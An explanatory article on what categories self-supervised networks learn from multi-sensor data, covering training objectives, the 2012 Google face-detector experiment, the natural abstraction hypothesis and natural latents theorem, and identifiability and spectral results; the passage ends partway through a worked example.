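# What neural networks learn from raw data from several sensors, and whether designers can predict it

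## How a network forms categories from unlabelled sensor data

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled recordings, which may come from cameras, microphones, radar, laser scanners or sensors worn on the body. It is appealing partly because labels cost more than recordings. Another reason, which Graves and Clancy (2019) point out in *Unsupervised learning*, is that a network trained to attach one label to each image is liable to ignore whatever the label does not require. If every label names the object in front, for example, the network may ignore the background. Training without labels removes this restriction, but it also removes the list of categories that the labels supplied. The network forms its own groupings, and researchers disagree about whether its designers can predict them.

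Researchers were interested in such groupings before today's large models existed. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) surveys robots that sorted objects into categories from sight, touch and hearing without supervision.

### From arrays of numbers to categories

A ten-second video clip reaches a network as arrays of numbers. *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the sound is a table of 1,024 time steps by 128 frequency bands, and the picture is one colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels. The software cuts both into small squares, 512 from the sound and 196 from the frame. Nothing in either array marks where a dog is or defines dogs as a category.

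Other sensors produce less familiar arrays. In *OctoSense*, Bisulco, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on data from a car whose sensors included an event camera, a laser scanner and a motion sensor. An event camera outputs a stream of the times at which individual pixels became brighter or darker. The laser scanner produces a 64 by 2,048 grid of distances, with gaps where no beam came back, and the motion sensor produces several fast-changing curves. Each kind of input is called a *modality*. Text is also a modality, but it is not a sensor reading, because people have already sorted the world into words before a network receives it.

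Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) note in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* that different fields use "concept", "category", "feature representation" and "symbol" interchangeably. In this section, an *encoder* is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's *embedding*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the embedding. A *category* is a group of inputs that the network treats as alike, whether or not people have a word for it.

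Suppose an encoder turns each of four short clips into just two numbers:

| Clip | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog barking in a kitchen | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Dog barking in a garden | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Radio playing in a kitchen | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Radio playing in a garden | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The first number is a feature that tracks the source of the sound, and the second tracks the place. The two dog clips lie 0.2 apart and the two kitchen clips lie 2.0 apart, so any method that groups these clips by distance will group them by source. If the encoder swapped the scales of the two numbers, the same method would group the clips by place, and neither grouping would be a mistake. The same ambiguity exists in real embeddings, although they have hundreds of numbers and their features seldom correspond to single numbers.

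In most networks the categories exist only implicitly, in distances like these, but some designs make them explicit. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta encoder for video and sound that assigns each piece of input, in varying shares, to learned reference points called prototypes. There are 4,096 prototypes for sound, 4,096 for video and 1,024 shared by both. The designers chose those totals and added a term that pushes the network to use the prototypes evenly, but they did not choose what any prototype stands for.

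### Three kinds of training objective

Training adjusts a network's internal weights to make a quantity, called the *training objective* or "loss", as small as possible. When there are no labels to match, the objective has to come from the data. *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) sorts label-free objectives into reconstruction, alignment (the best-known form is contrastive learning) and prediction between embeddings.

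Reconstruction asks the network to rebuild its input. An encoder *f* compresses the input *x*, a decoder *g* tries to restore it, and training minimises the average difference *d* between the two:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,d\big(g(f(x)),\,x\big)\big]$$

Most current versions first hide part of the input. Gong and colleagues hide 75% of the squares and measure the error only on those, so the network has to infer them from the rest.

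Reconstruction error is summed over pixels, so it gives the most weight to properties that fill many pixels, and these are often not the ones that identify an object. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split a set of small photographs into components, ordered by how much of the pixel variation each explained. A classifier trained on the top components, which together explained 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on the bottom components, which together explained only 20%, reached 55%. Balestriero and LeCun also found networks with the same reconstruction error whose embeddings gave accuracies from 50% to almost 90% on a ten-class image task. This makes it hard to predict a network's features from its training objective.

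Designers of a network with several sensors must also choose how to measure error. Bisulco and colleagues report that training with a plain squared error works poorly across sensors whose data differ so much. They first trained a separate compressor for each sensor, using the logarithm of distance for the laser scanner and extra weighting for the sparse event data, and then trained the main network to predict the compressed codes. Each of these choices changes how much losing a given detail adds to the error.

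*Contrastive learning* drops the rebuilding. It pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes those of non-matching inputs apart. Its standard formula, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For a batch of *N* clips, each with a picture and a sound, it takes this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

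Here *s*<sub>ik</sub> is the similarity between the embedding of picture *i* and that of sound *k*, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction is the probability of picking the right sound for a picture out of all the sounds in the batch.

In the example of the four clips above, an encoder that gives every clip the same embedding can do no better than chance, and its loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the embeddings encode only the source, the kitchen dog and the garden dog still match equally well, and the loss can fall no lower than log 2, about 0.69. Encoding the place as well, which can be detected from both the image and the echo, separates the two dogs and lets the loss approach zero. But if all the clips in every batch came from one kitchen, the place would not help distinguish them, so training would not favour encoding it.

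The non-matching examples partly determine which features the network learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech to pick out the true continuation of a recording from false ones, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the speech sounds from the embedding. Accuracy was 57.3% when the false continuations came only from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came only from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the network can identify false continuations by a change of voice, so it can succeed while encoding less of what the person is saying.

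The third objective predicts the embedding of one part of the input from the embedding of another. In the notation of Dutta and colleagues, the input splits into a visible context *c* and a hidden target *t*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\,g(f(c)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar f(t)\big)\,\big\|^2$$

The predictor *g* takes the context's embedding as input. A second encoder, typically a slowly updated copy of the first, produces the target's embedding. The "sg" (stop-gradient) means training does not adjust the target to make the prediction easier. These networks are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. *Human-JEPA* (2026) lists versions for images, video, laser scans, point clouds and audio.

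An obvious cheat threatens this objective. If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers for everything, every prediction is perfect and the embedding is worthless. The slow copy and the stop-gradient are there to prevent this collapse, though they are not the only remedy. Robson, Mentu and colleagues (2026), in *LeAVJEPA*, do without both:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|\bar z - z_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(\{z_i\})$$

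Each *z*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of one of *M* partial or complete views of the same clip, and *z̄* is the average over the complete views, which have both picture and sound. The first term draws each *z*<sub>i</sub> and *z̄* together. The second spreads the embeddings of different clips into an even, bell-shaped cloud. Without the second term, the embeddings collapsed, and without the first, the network learned nothing useful.

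The most telling test changed the views but not the formula. When some views held only sound and others only video, the embeddings of clips showing the same kind of event ended up near one another. Sound-only and video-only views were also close together, although they shared no input. When every view held both sound and video, the loss was still low and the embeddings were still well spread, but the features were only about as good as those from training on sound alone, apparently because the network could make the views agree using just one modality.

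Working systems often combine these objectives. Gong and colleagues add a contrastive term to a reconstruction term. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a survey of models for body-worn sensors, describes the use of both on unlabelled movement data.

### What "significant" and "predict" can mean

A feature can be significant in three ways. It is *kept* if the embedding still contains the information, it *dominates* if it accounts for most of the distance between embeddings, and it is *used* if changing it changes the network's output. In the table of four clips, the place is kept because the sign of the second number identifies it in every clip. It accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so it doesn't dominate, but a device that switches on the kitchen light could still use it.

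*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on new examples, so it had kept and used both. Yet the simple property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the complicated one about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, attributes this partly to the order of learning and partly to there being more ways to represent a complicated property. The network was trained on artificial inputs with labels, so these percentages are little guide to what happens with cameras and microphones. But they do show that the share of variance a property explains is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. This complicates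 the use of tools such as sparse autoencoders, which look for features in an embedding, and feature attribution, which divides an output among the parts of an input.

Information that a network keeps can be easy or hard to extract from its embeddings. In the speech network of van den Oord and colleagues, a simple *probe* (a small model trained to predict a chosen property from an embedding) identified which of 251 people was speaking 97.4% of the time. The same type of probe identified the speech sound 64.6% of the time, and a slightly more complex probe raised that to 72.5%. The embeddings therefore contained information about speech sounds that the simple probe could not extract.

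The objective may also determine what information the embedding keeps without determining the distances within it. *Social-JEPA* (2026) argues that once the bare prediction objective reaches zero error, any reversible linear change to the embedding leaves the error at zero, provided the predictor changes to match. Stretching one axis is such a change. It preserves the information but alters the distances, so the prediction objective alone cannot determine which feature dominates. Robson and colleagues remove much of this freedom by requiring the embeddings to form an even cloud, but that constraint comes from the designers rather than from the dogs or kitchens in the data.

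Designers can sometimes easily predict which information will survive training. The Meta encoder takes single-channel sound, so it has no access to the differences in sound between two ears that help people locate a source. A designer could predict from this, before training the encoder, that it would do poorly at matching sounds to positions. When tested, it scored between 50% and 52%, where chance is 50% and people reach about 94%.

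Predicting *which categories form* is harder, because it requires knowing how much each surviving feature contributes to the distances relative to the others. Someone could know everything the four-clip encoder retains (source and place) without knowing that it sorts by source. Predicting *which categories are used* is a separate problem, because the part that uses them is often added later. Bisulco and colleagues trained separate probes on one finished embedding to estimate depth, motion, object type and steering angle, and each probe could draw on different features. Some of the features used may be *shortcuts*, which serve the objective but are not what the designers wanted the network to learn.

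### The Google experiment of 2012

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from images that nobody had labelled as containing faces. They took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion adjustable weights for three days on 1,000 machines. They trained it to reconstruct its input, with a penalty for activating many groups of units at once.

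The researchers then showed the trained network 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces, and measured how well each unit's activity alone separated faces from everything else. They repeated the test for cat faces and human bodies. The table compares the accuracy of the best unit in each case with that of simpler alternatives.

| | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best simple image filter | Best unit after training |
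|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% |

The face unit also kept responding when the researchers enlarged, shifted or turned the faces, which a simple template would not do. Still, these detectors are modest. Answering "no" for every image already scores 64.8%, and although the network trained without labels, the researchers used labelled images to pick the best unit at the best of 20 thresholds. They searched for three things that people have names for, so the result doesn't show what the other units responded to.

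The result supports more than one explanation of where the face unit came from. The faces in the data mattered: when Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a standard detector found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, below that of the simple filter. The network's design also mattered. Without the layers that even out local contrast, the best face unit reached 78.5%, and two more ordinary reconstruction networks, trained on the same machines for the same three days, reached 72.3% and 70.9%. The network may have found faces because they are a real division in the world, because they were common enough in YouTube frames to be worth encoding under its training objective, or because this architecture happened to suit them.

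There are three broad views on which categories a network will form and whether designers can predict them. One is that the world fixes the categories, so any capable network with enough data will arrive at much the same ones. Another is that designers can calculate the categories before training from the data and the training objective. The third is that the categories depend on the sensors, the network's design and chance, and that designers will mostly have to train the network and see which categories it forms.

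## The view that the world itself fixes the categories

People who think the world fixes the categories would say that Le and colleagues found a face detector because faces share a layout that few other things have, and representing that layout helps a network model millions of video frames. It would help another network trained on the same frames just as much, so that network would learn to detect faces too. Philosophers use the term *natural kinds* for groupings that belong to the world and not to human convention, but they disagree about which groupings qualify and whether any do.

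The most developed form of this view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth has set out since about 2020, largely in posts on the online forum LessWrong. An abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps whatever helps to predict something else. LessWrong's reference page *Natural Abstraction* divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", because the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second is that these summaries are natural, meaning that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn roughly the same ones.

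### The three claims of the hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims, called abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan review the arguments for them in *Natural Abstractions* (2023).

*Abstractability* is the claim that a short summary of a system is usually enough to predict its effects at a distance. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise swamps a hair's effects long before they could reach the mouse. Another of the review's examples is a turning gear. The average motion of the atoms in any small patch, together with the patch's distance from the axle, is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but the jiggling of a single atom leaves almost no trace elsewhere. Wentworth's explanation is that influences pick up noise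 at each step as they pass from neighbour to neighbour, so only information that passes along almost perfectly gets far.

*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports it by pointing to how babies learn words. A baby can pick up a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to choose among all the possible ways of grouping objects. The baby must therefore have done most of the grouping before hearing the word.

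*Convergence* is the claim that other minds, including neural networks, learn the same summaries. All of them are much smaller than the world, so they have to discard most of the available information, and most need to predict similar things. The claim allows for differences in experience. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will form one after very few examples.

If abstractability and convergence both hold, a designer could in principle predict a network's categories from facts about the world. If human-compatibility also holds, people will already have words for most of those categories.

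### Similar claims about neural networks

Chris Olah and colleagues, who study the insides of networks, made a similar proposal in *Zoom In* (2020). They proposed that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks, and called this universality. A *circuit* is a set of connected units that computes one feature from others, such as a curve detector built from line detectors. Universality goes further than Wentworth's hypothesis, which concerns the information a network holds but not how the network computes it. Olah and colleagues called the claim speculative, and their examples came from networks trained on images.

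*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, claims that networks trained on different data and modalities, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats a picture and a sound of the same event as two shadows of it.

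Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar embeddings. Fewer embeddings work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have less room to differ. A larger network is more likely to find the best available embedding, whatever its architecture. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

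They add a mathematical argument about what the networks would converge to. Take a contrastive network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations that do not. In an idealised case, training brings the similarity between two embeddings to

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle \approx \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where *P*(*x*<sub>a</sub>, *x*<sub>b</sub>) is the probability that the two observations occur together and *c* is a constant. If a doorbell and a barking dog occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the similarity of their embeddings is log 4 plus the constant. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sound, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sounds, because both simply count events. A network trained on the images and a network trained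 on the sounds would end up with the same pattern of similarities.

This argument covers both the information that embeddings contain and the distances between them, which determine which features dominate. But its central assumption is false for real sensors, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a microphone cannot distinguish a red car from a blue one. Their main test across modalities compared image networks with language models, which learn from text rather than sensor readings.

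*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of networks, gives a simpler example. It describes a network trained on images from a simulation of a car in a valley. The network learned to predict the next frame after a random push to the left or right. The embeddings of the frames formed a single curve, and neighbouring points on it corresponded to neighbouring positions of the car. When the researchers moved an embedding along this curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly up or down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the predicted frame became garbled.

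According to Goodfire, concepts "arise from the structure of the world reflected in training data". The simulation is an easy case because little in it changes apart from the car's motion. If the explanation is right, concepts would also depend heavily on the training data, which reflect only the parts of the world that somebody chose to record.

### The natural latents theorem

These arguments make convergence plausible but don't guarantee it. Wentworth and Lorell prove a guarantee that applies under certain conditions. They study *latents*, variables that are not observed directly but that a model uses to explain its observations. Temperature, for example, is a latent in a model of how gas molecules move. Two models can make identical predictions with quite different latents, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when one model's latent must be a function of the other's, meaning that someone who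 knew the second latent's value could work out the first's.

The mathematics applies to any data that come in two or more parts. Here the parts are *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, the recordings from two sensors. The theorem uses two properties that a latent Λ can have:

- **Mediation:** to someone who knows Λ, neither recording gives any further information about the other. In symbols, *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
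- **Redundancy:** each recording is enough on its own to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately one. An observer can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once the observer knows it, studying the molecules in one portion provides almost no further information about those in a distant portion.

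For example, suppose one sensor records 1,000 flips of a biased coin and another records the next 1,000. The share of heads in either recording estimates the coin's bias with a standard error of at most about 0.016. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, one sensor might record 597 heads and the other 611, and both shares are close to 0.6. The bias is therefore approximately redundant. It also mediates exactly, because someone who knows that the bias is 0.6 learns nothing about the second 1,000 flips from the first. These two properties make the bias an approximate natural latent.

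Other summaries of the same flips have only one of the properties. The side that came up more often is close to redundant, since it is usually the same in both recordings. But it does not mediate, because someone who knows only that heads came up more often could still learn from the first recording whether to expect about 550 heads in the second or about 950. The complete list of the first sensor's flips mediates, because the first recording contains nothing more to learn. It is not redundant, since nobody could reconstruct it from the second recording.

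#### The proof in both directions

Wentworth and Lorell first show that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent, and fix a value of Λ. The two recordings are then independent, and so are *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>), because each depends on only one recording. But these two are always equal, because both are Λ′. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If each had a 90% chance of being "heads" and a 10% chance of being "tails", for example, they would differ 18% of the time. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which means Λ determines Λ′.

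The result survives small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If mediation fails by ε<sub>med</sub> and redundancy by at most ε<sub>red</sub> for each sensor, then the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is bounded by

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

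They calculate the bound for two batches of 1,000 flips, assuming every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the side that won the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. The mediation error is zero, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

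Suppose two networks, A and B, learn from the same pair of sensors and make the same predictions about the recordings. Each has a latent that mediates between the sensors. If A's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator B uses determines it. If B's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, and the networks encode the same concept in different ways.

Conversely, A's latent has this guarantee only if it is natural. B could use any mediator, including the complete recording from either sensor, so the guarantee requires each recording on its own to determine A's latent. A's latent is therefore redundant, and because the theorem already assumes that it mediates, it is natural. The converse would fail without that assumption, because a constant latent is determined by every mediator even though it explains nothing.

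#### A looser definition

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work also used a weaker kind of latent, which they call stochastic. The recordings need not determine a stochastic latent, but once someone has either recording, the other must add no information about it. In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gives the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still does not know the exact temperature. The mirror and the skin each determine a coarser latent, which is whether the temperature is above or below that point.

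The post's title states its theorem (∃ means "there exists"), which is that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one that each recording determines, at least approximately. The original proof, from August 2025, contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026. In the mirror example, applying the theorem turns a smooth quantity into a category with two members. The boundary between them depends on the temperature at which the mirror fogs, so the category depends partly on the "sensors" as well as on the room.

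### What the view promises a designer

If most useful categories were natural latents, a designer could look for them in the recordings alone, before training anything. Each would be a quantity that every sensor reveals on its own and that accounts for everything the sensors have in common. Any network that predicted the recordings correctly, and whose latents explained the connection between the sensors, would have to contain that quantity, so the designer could change the architecture and still expect to find it. People's concepts would contain it too if they explained the same connection.

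Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why training might favour natural latents, though they do not prove that it does. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every mediator determines it. A network that has to predict one part of its input from another, and can pass only a little information between them, will therefore often represent the natural latent. The natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so a network that has to work when one input is unreliable will often track it. Robson and colleagues created a similar pressure when they trained LeAVJEPA to give similar embeddings to sound-only and video-only views of a clip.

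The theorem is about information, however, and doesn't determine the distances between embeddings. If the picture and the sound in the four-clip example each reveal the source and the place, and have nothing else in common, then the natural latent is the source and place together, whether a network groups the clips by source or by place.

Jenner and colleagues raise a similar problem with the gear. Any patch of it reveals both its speed and its temperature, and so any mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus the temperature. People treat speed and temperature as separate concepts and have no use for the mixture, but the mathematics groups all the redundant information into one block. The mathematics also doesn't require the information to be accessible, so a network could in theory hold a natural latent in a form as hard to read as an encrypted file, and no practical probe would find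 it.

### Are useful concepts natural latents?

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that many datasets have none. An exact one exists only if the recordings are independent given some quantity that can be determined from each recording alone. Many useful concepts do not meet this condition. A camera can detect a sleeping dog that a microphone cannot, so "dog" is not redundant across the two sensors. It may still be the category the designer cares about most, but the theorem does not guarantee that a second network will have it.

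Jenner and colleagues made the general form of this objection in 2023. They found that none of the theorems then available showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that abstractions are distinct from one another, or that they are simple. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem gives a cleaner result about translation between models, but it assumes that both models already have latents that mediate and that they make exactly the same predictions about the recordings. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this agreement, and the predictions of two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree exactly.

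Another difficulty is that redundancy depends on how the data are divided. Suppose two microphones pick up a voice equally well, each with some noise of its own. The voice is redundant, because either microphone is enough to hear it. An engineer could instead store the recordings as their sum and their difference, which together are enough to recover the originals. The voice cancels out of the difference, so only the sum contains it and it is no longer redundant. Jenner and colleagues give an equivalent example from physics, in which two particles can have redundant information when described by their positions but none when described by their centre of mass and separation.

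Wentworth replies that the world supplies a preferred division. Physical influences pass between neighbouring regions, so a sensible description keeps separate places separate. Jenner and colleagues are not convinced, because physicists regularly use both descriptions of the particles. In a machine with several sensors, the hardware provides an obvious division, but the natural latents then depend partly on the hardware. If a designer replaced the microphone with a radar, the two sensors could no longer both detect barking, but they might both detect the dog's speed.

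On the broader objection, Wentworth agrees that the theorems don't prove the main claims and that experiments will have to settle them. Wentworth and Lorell expect those experiments to support the claims because people already understand one another's words, networks contain many features that people recognise, and engineers can merge parts of different networks into one that works. They conclude that shared concepts are "the default outcome to at least a large extent".

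These observations are evidence for convergence, but weaker evidence that the world causes it. People have similar brains and senses, and most of the networks in question learned from text and photographs that people made. They might agree for those reasons even if the world allowed many other sets of categories. Jenner and colleagues describe the measurements of agreement between networks as mixed. Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* holds that minds often converge but predicts that a change of architecture or training could undo the convergence.

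Defenders can explain some disagreements in the same way as the missing concept of snow. A network may lack a natural category because its data never required it. This explanation is reasonable, but it turns the hypothesis into a claim about what networks *can* learn. To predict what a particular network *will* learn, a designer also has to know what its sensors recorded and what its training objective rewarded.

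## The view that categories can be calculated from the data and the training objective

On this view, Le and colleagues' network learned to detect faces because doing so helped to minimize the training objective on ten million video frames. The designers had both the objective and the frames before training began, so in principle they could have calculated what the network would learn.

Researchers have tried to calculate the categories in two ways. Proofs of *identifiability* assume a process that generates the data and show that training must recover certain hidden causes, apart from stated ambiguities. Spectral theory calculates the features from how often different inputs occur together, without assuming such a process.

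### Recovering the causes that two sensors share

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove such a result for contrastive learning with two modalities. They assume that hidden variables of three types produce each pair of recordings:

- **Content** (*c*) has exactly the same value in both recordings.
- **Style** (*s*) affects both recordings, but its value can change from one to the other.
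- **Modality-specific variables** (*m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>) each affect only one recording.

The recordings are then

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2)$$

where *s̃* is the possibly altered style, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> represent everything that happens between the hidden variables and the sensor's output. Suppose a camera and a microphone record a barking dog. The dog's distance could be content, because it affects both the dog's apparent size and the loudness of the bark. Its excitement could be style, if it shows in the posture and the bark to different degrees. The colour of its coat affects only the picture, and the hum of a fridge out of view affects only the sound.

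Daunhawer and colleagues also assume that *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are smooth and reversible, so each recording determines every variable that went into it. Content therefore meets Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. It might not meet their mediation condition, because style can still make the two recordings statistically dependent, even given content.

An encoder *block-identifies* the content if its output is a reversible function of the content alone, so that anyone with the output could work out all of the content. "Block" means that the encoder recovers the content variables as a group rather than one by one. If the content is the dog's distance and size, the encoder could output their sum and difference, or any other reversible function of the two.

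The theorem states that contrastive learning block-identifies the content if the encoders have as many outputs as there are content variables and training reaches the minimum. With many non-matching examples, the contrastive loss behaves like

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(g_1(x_1)) + H(g_2(x_2))\big]$$

where *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the encoders and *H* (entropy) measures how evenly their outputs spread over the available range. The distance term reaches zero only if the two encoders always agree. They cannot always agree if their outputs depend on style, which sometimes changes between the recordings, or on a variable that only one recording contains. That leaves the content. The entropy terms stop the encoders from ignoring part of it, because the outputs can fill the whole range evenly only if they preserve all the content.

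Daunhawer and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known hidden variables, where each style variable had a 75% chance of changing between the two recordings. They trained the encoders and then tried to predict each type of variable from the embedding. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Relations among the hidden variables | Content | Style | Modality-specific |
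|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correlations within each type | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Content influences style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The high figures for style do not contradict the theorem. When content influences style, style is partly predictable from content. When the content variables are correlated, they take up less space in the embedding, which leaves some for style.

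A second test paired computer-generated pictures of objects with written descriptions. Embeddings of at least three or four numbers contained the object's shape and position, which the picture and the description always shared. The embeddings mostly lacked the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which appeared only in the picture. But they contained some information about which of five styles of phrasing the description used, although this couldn't be inferred from the picture. A classifier identified the phrasing 48–80% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables.

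That assumption seriously limits the theorem's use for predicting categories, because distance and loudness are continuous but whether a sound comes from a dog or a radio is not. The theorem also requires content to match exactly in every pair, so it doesn't cover a dog that sometimes sleeps silently in front of the camera. And because the encoder may scramble the content, the theorem doesn't determine the distances between embeddings.

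The theorem also assumes that the designer has matched the size of the embedding to the amount of content. Daunhawer and colleagues found that an encoder with a larger embedding than the content requires also encodes factors that the modalities share only loosely. A designer therefore needs to know which of these factors the network will encode first.

### Ranking features by how strongly the inputs share them

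Spectral theory gives such a ranking. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, apply it to a wide range of training methods. They start from pairs, each made up of an input *x* and a "context" *a*, which could be a sound recorded at the same moment, an altered copy of *x* or even a label. All that matters is how much more often *x* and *a* occur together than they would by chance. This ratio also appeared in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence, and it splits into a sum:

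$$\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)} = 1 + s_1\mu_1(x)\nu_1(a) + s_2\mu_2(x)\nu_2(a) + \dots$$

If *x* is an image and *a* is a sound, each μ<sub>i</sub> gives every image a score and each ν<sub>i</sub> gives every sound a score. Mathematicians call these scores *singular functions* and the numbers *s*<sub>i</sub> *singular values*. The scores μ<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>1</sub> have the strongest correlation possible across matching pairs, and *s*<sub>1</sub> is that correlation. The next two scores have the strongest correlation possible among scores uncorrelated with the first two, and so on. The 1 at the start comes from giving everything the same score, which conveys no information.

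If any other score had a singular value of 1, the image and the sound would each determine it exactly, so it would be redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Smaller values show how far a feature falls short of this redundancy. For example, the presence of a dog can have a high singular value even if the dog is sometimes silent.

Training finds these functions because of the form of the loss. In one version of contrastive learning, an image encoder Φ and a sound encoder Ψ each output *d* numbers, and the loss is

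$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}\big[\Phi(x)\cdot\Psi(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[(\Phi(x)\cdot\Psi(a))^2\big]$$

*Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is the average squared difference between Φ(*x*)·Ψ(*a*) and the ratio above, apart from a constant that training cannot change. A dot product of *d* numbers can reproduce only *d* terms of the sum. By a theorem Erhard Schmidt published in 1907, the error is smallest when those are the terms with the largest singular values. Zhai and colleagues subtract the average from the embeddings, so the network doesn't use any of its *d* numbers on the constant term.

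### An example with four images and four sounds

Suppose a camera records equal numbers of dogs, cats, cars and trucks, and a microphone picks up one of four sounds each time, with these probabilities:

| Image | Bark | Meow | Hum | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

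Each column also adds up to 1, so the four sounds are equally common.

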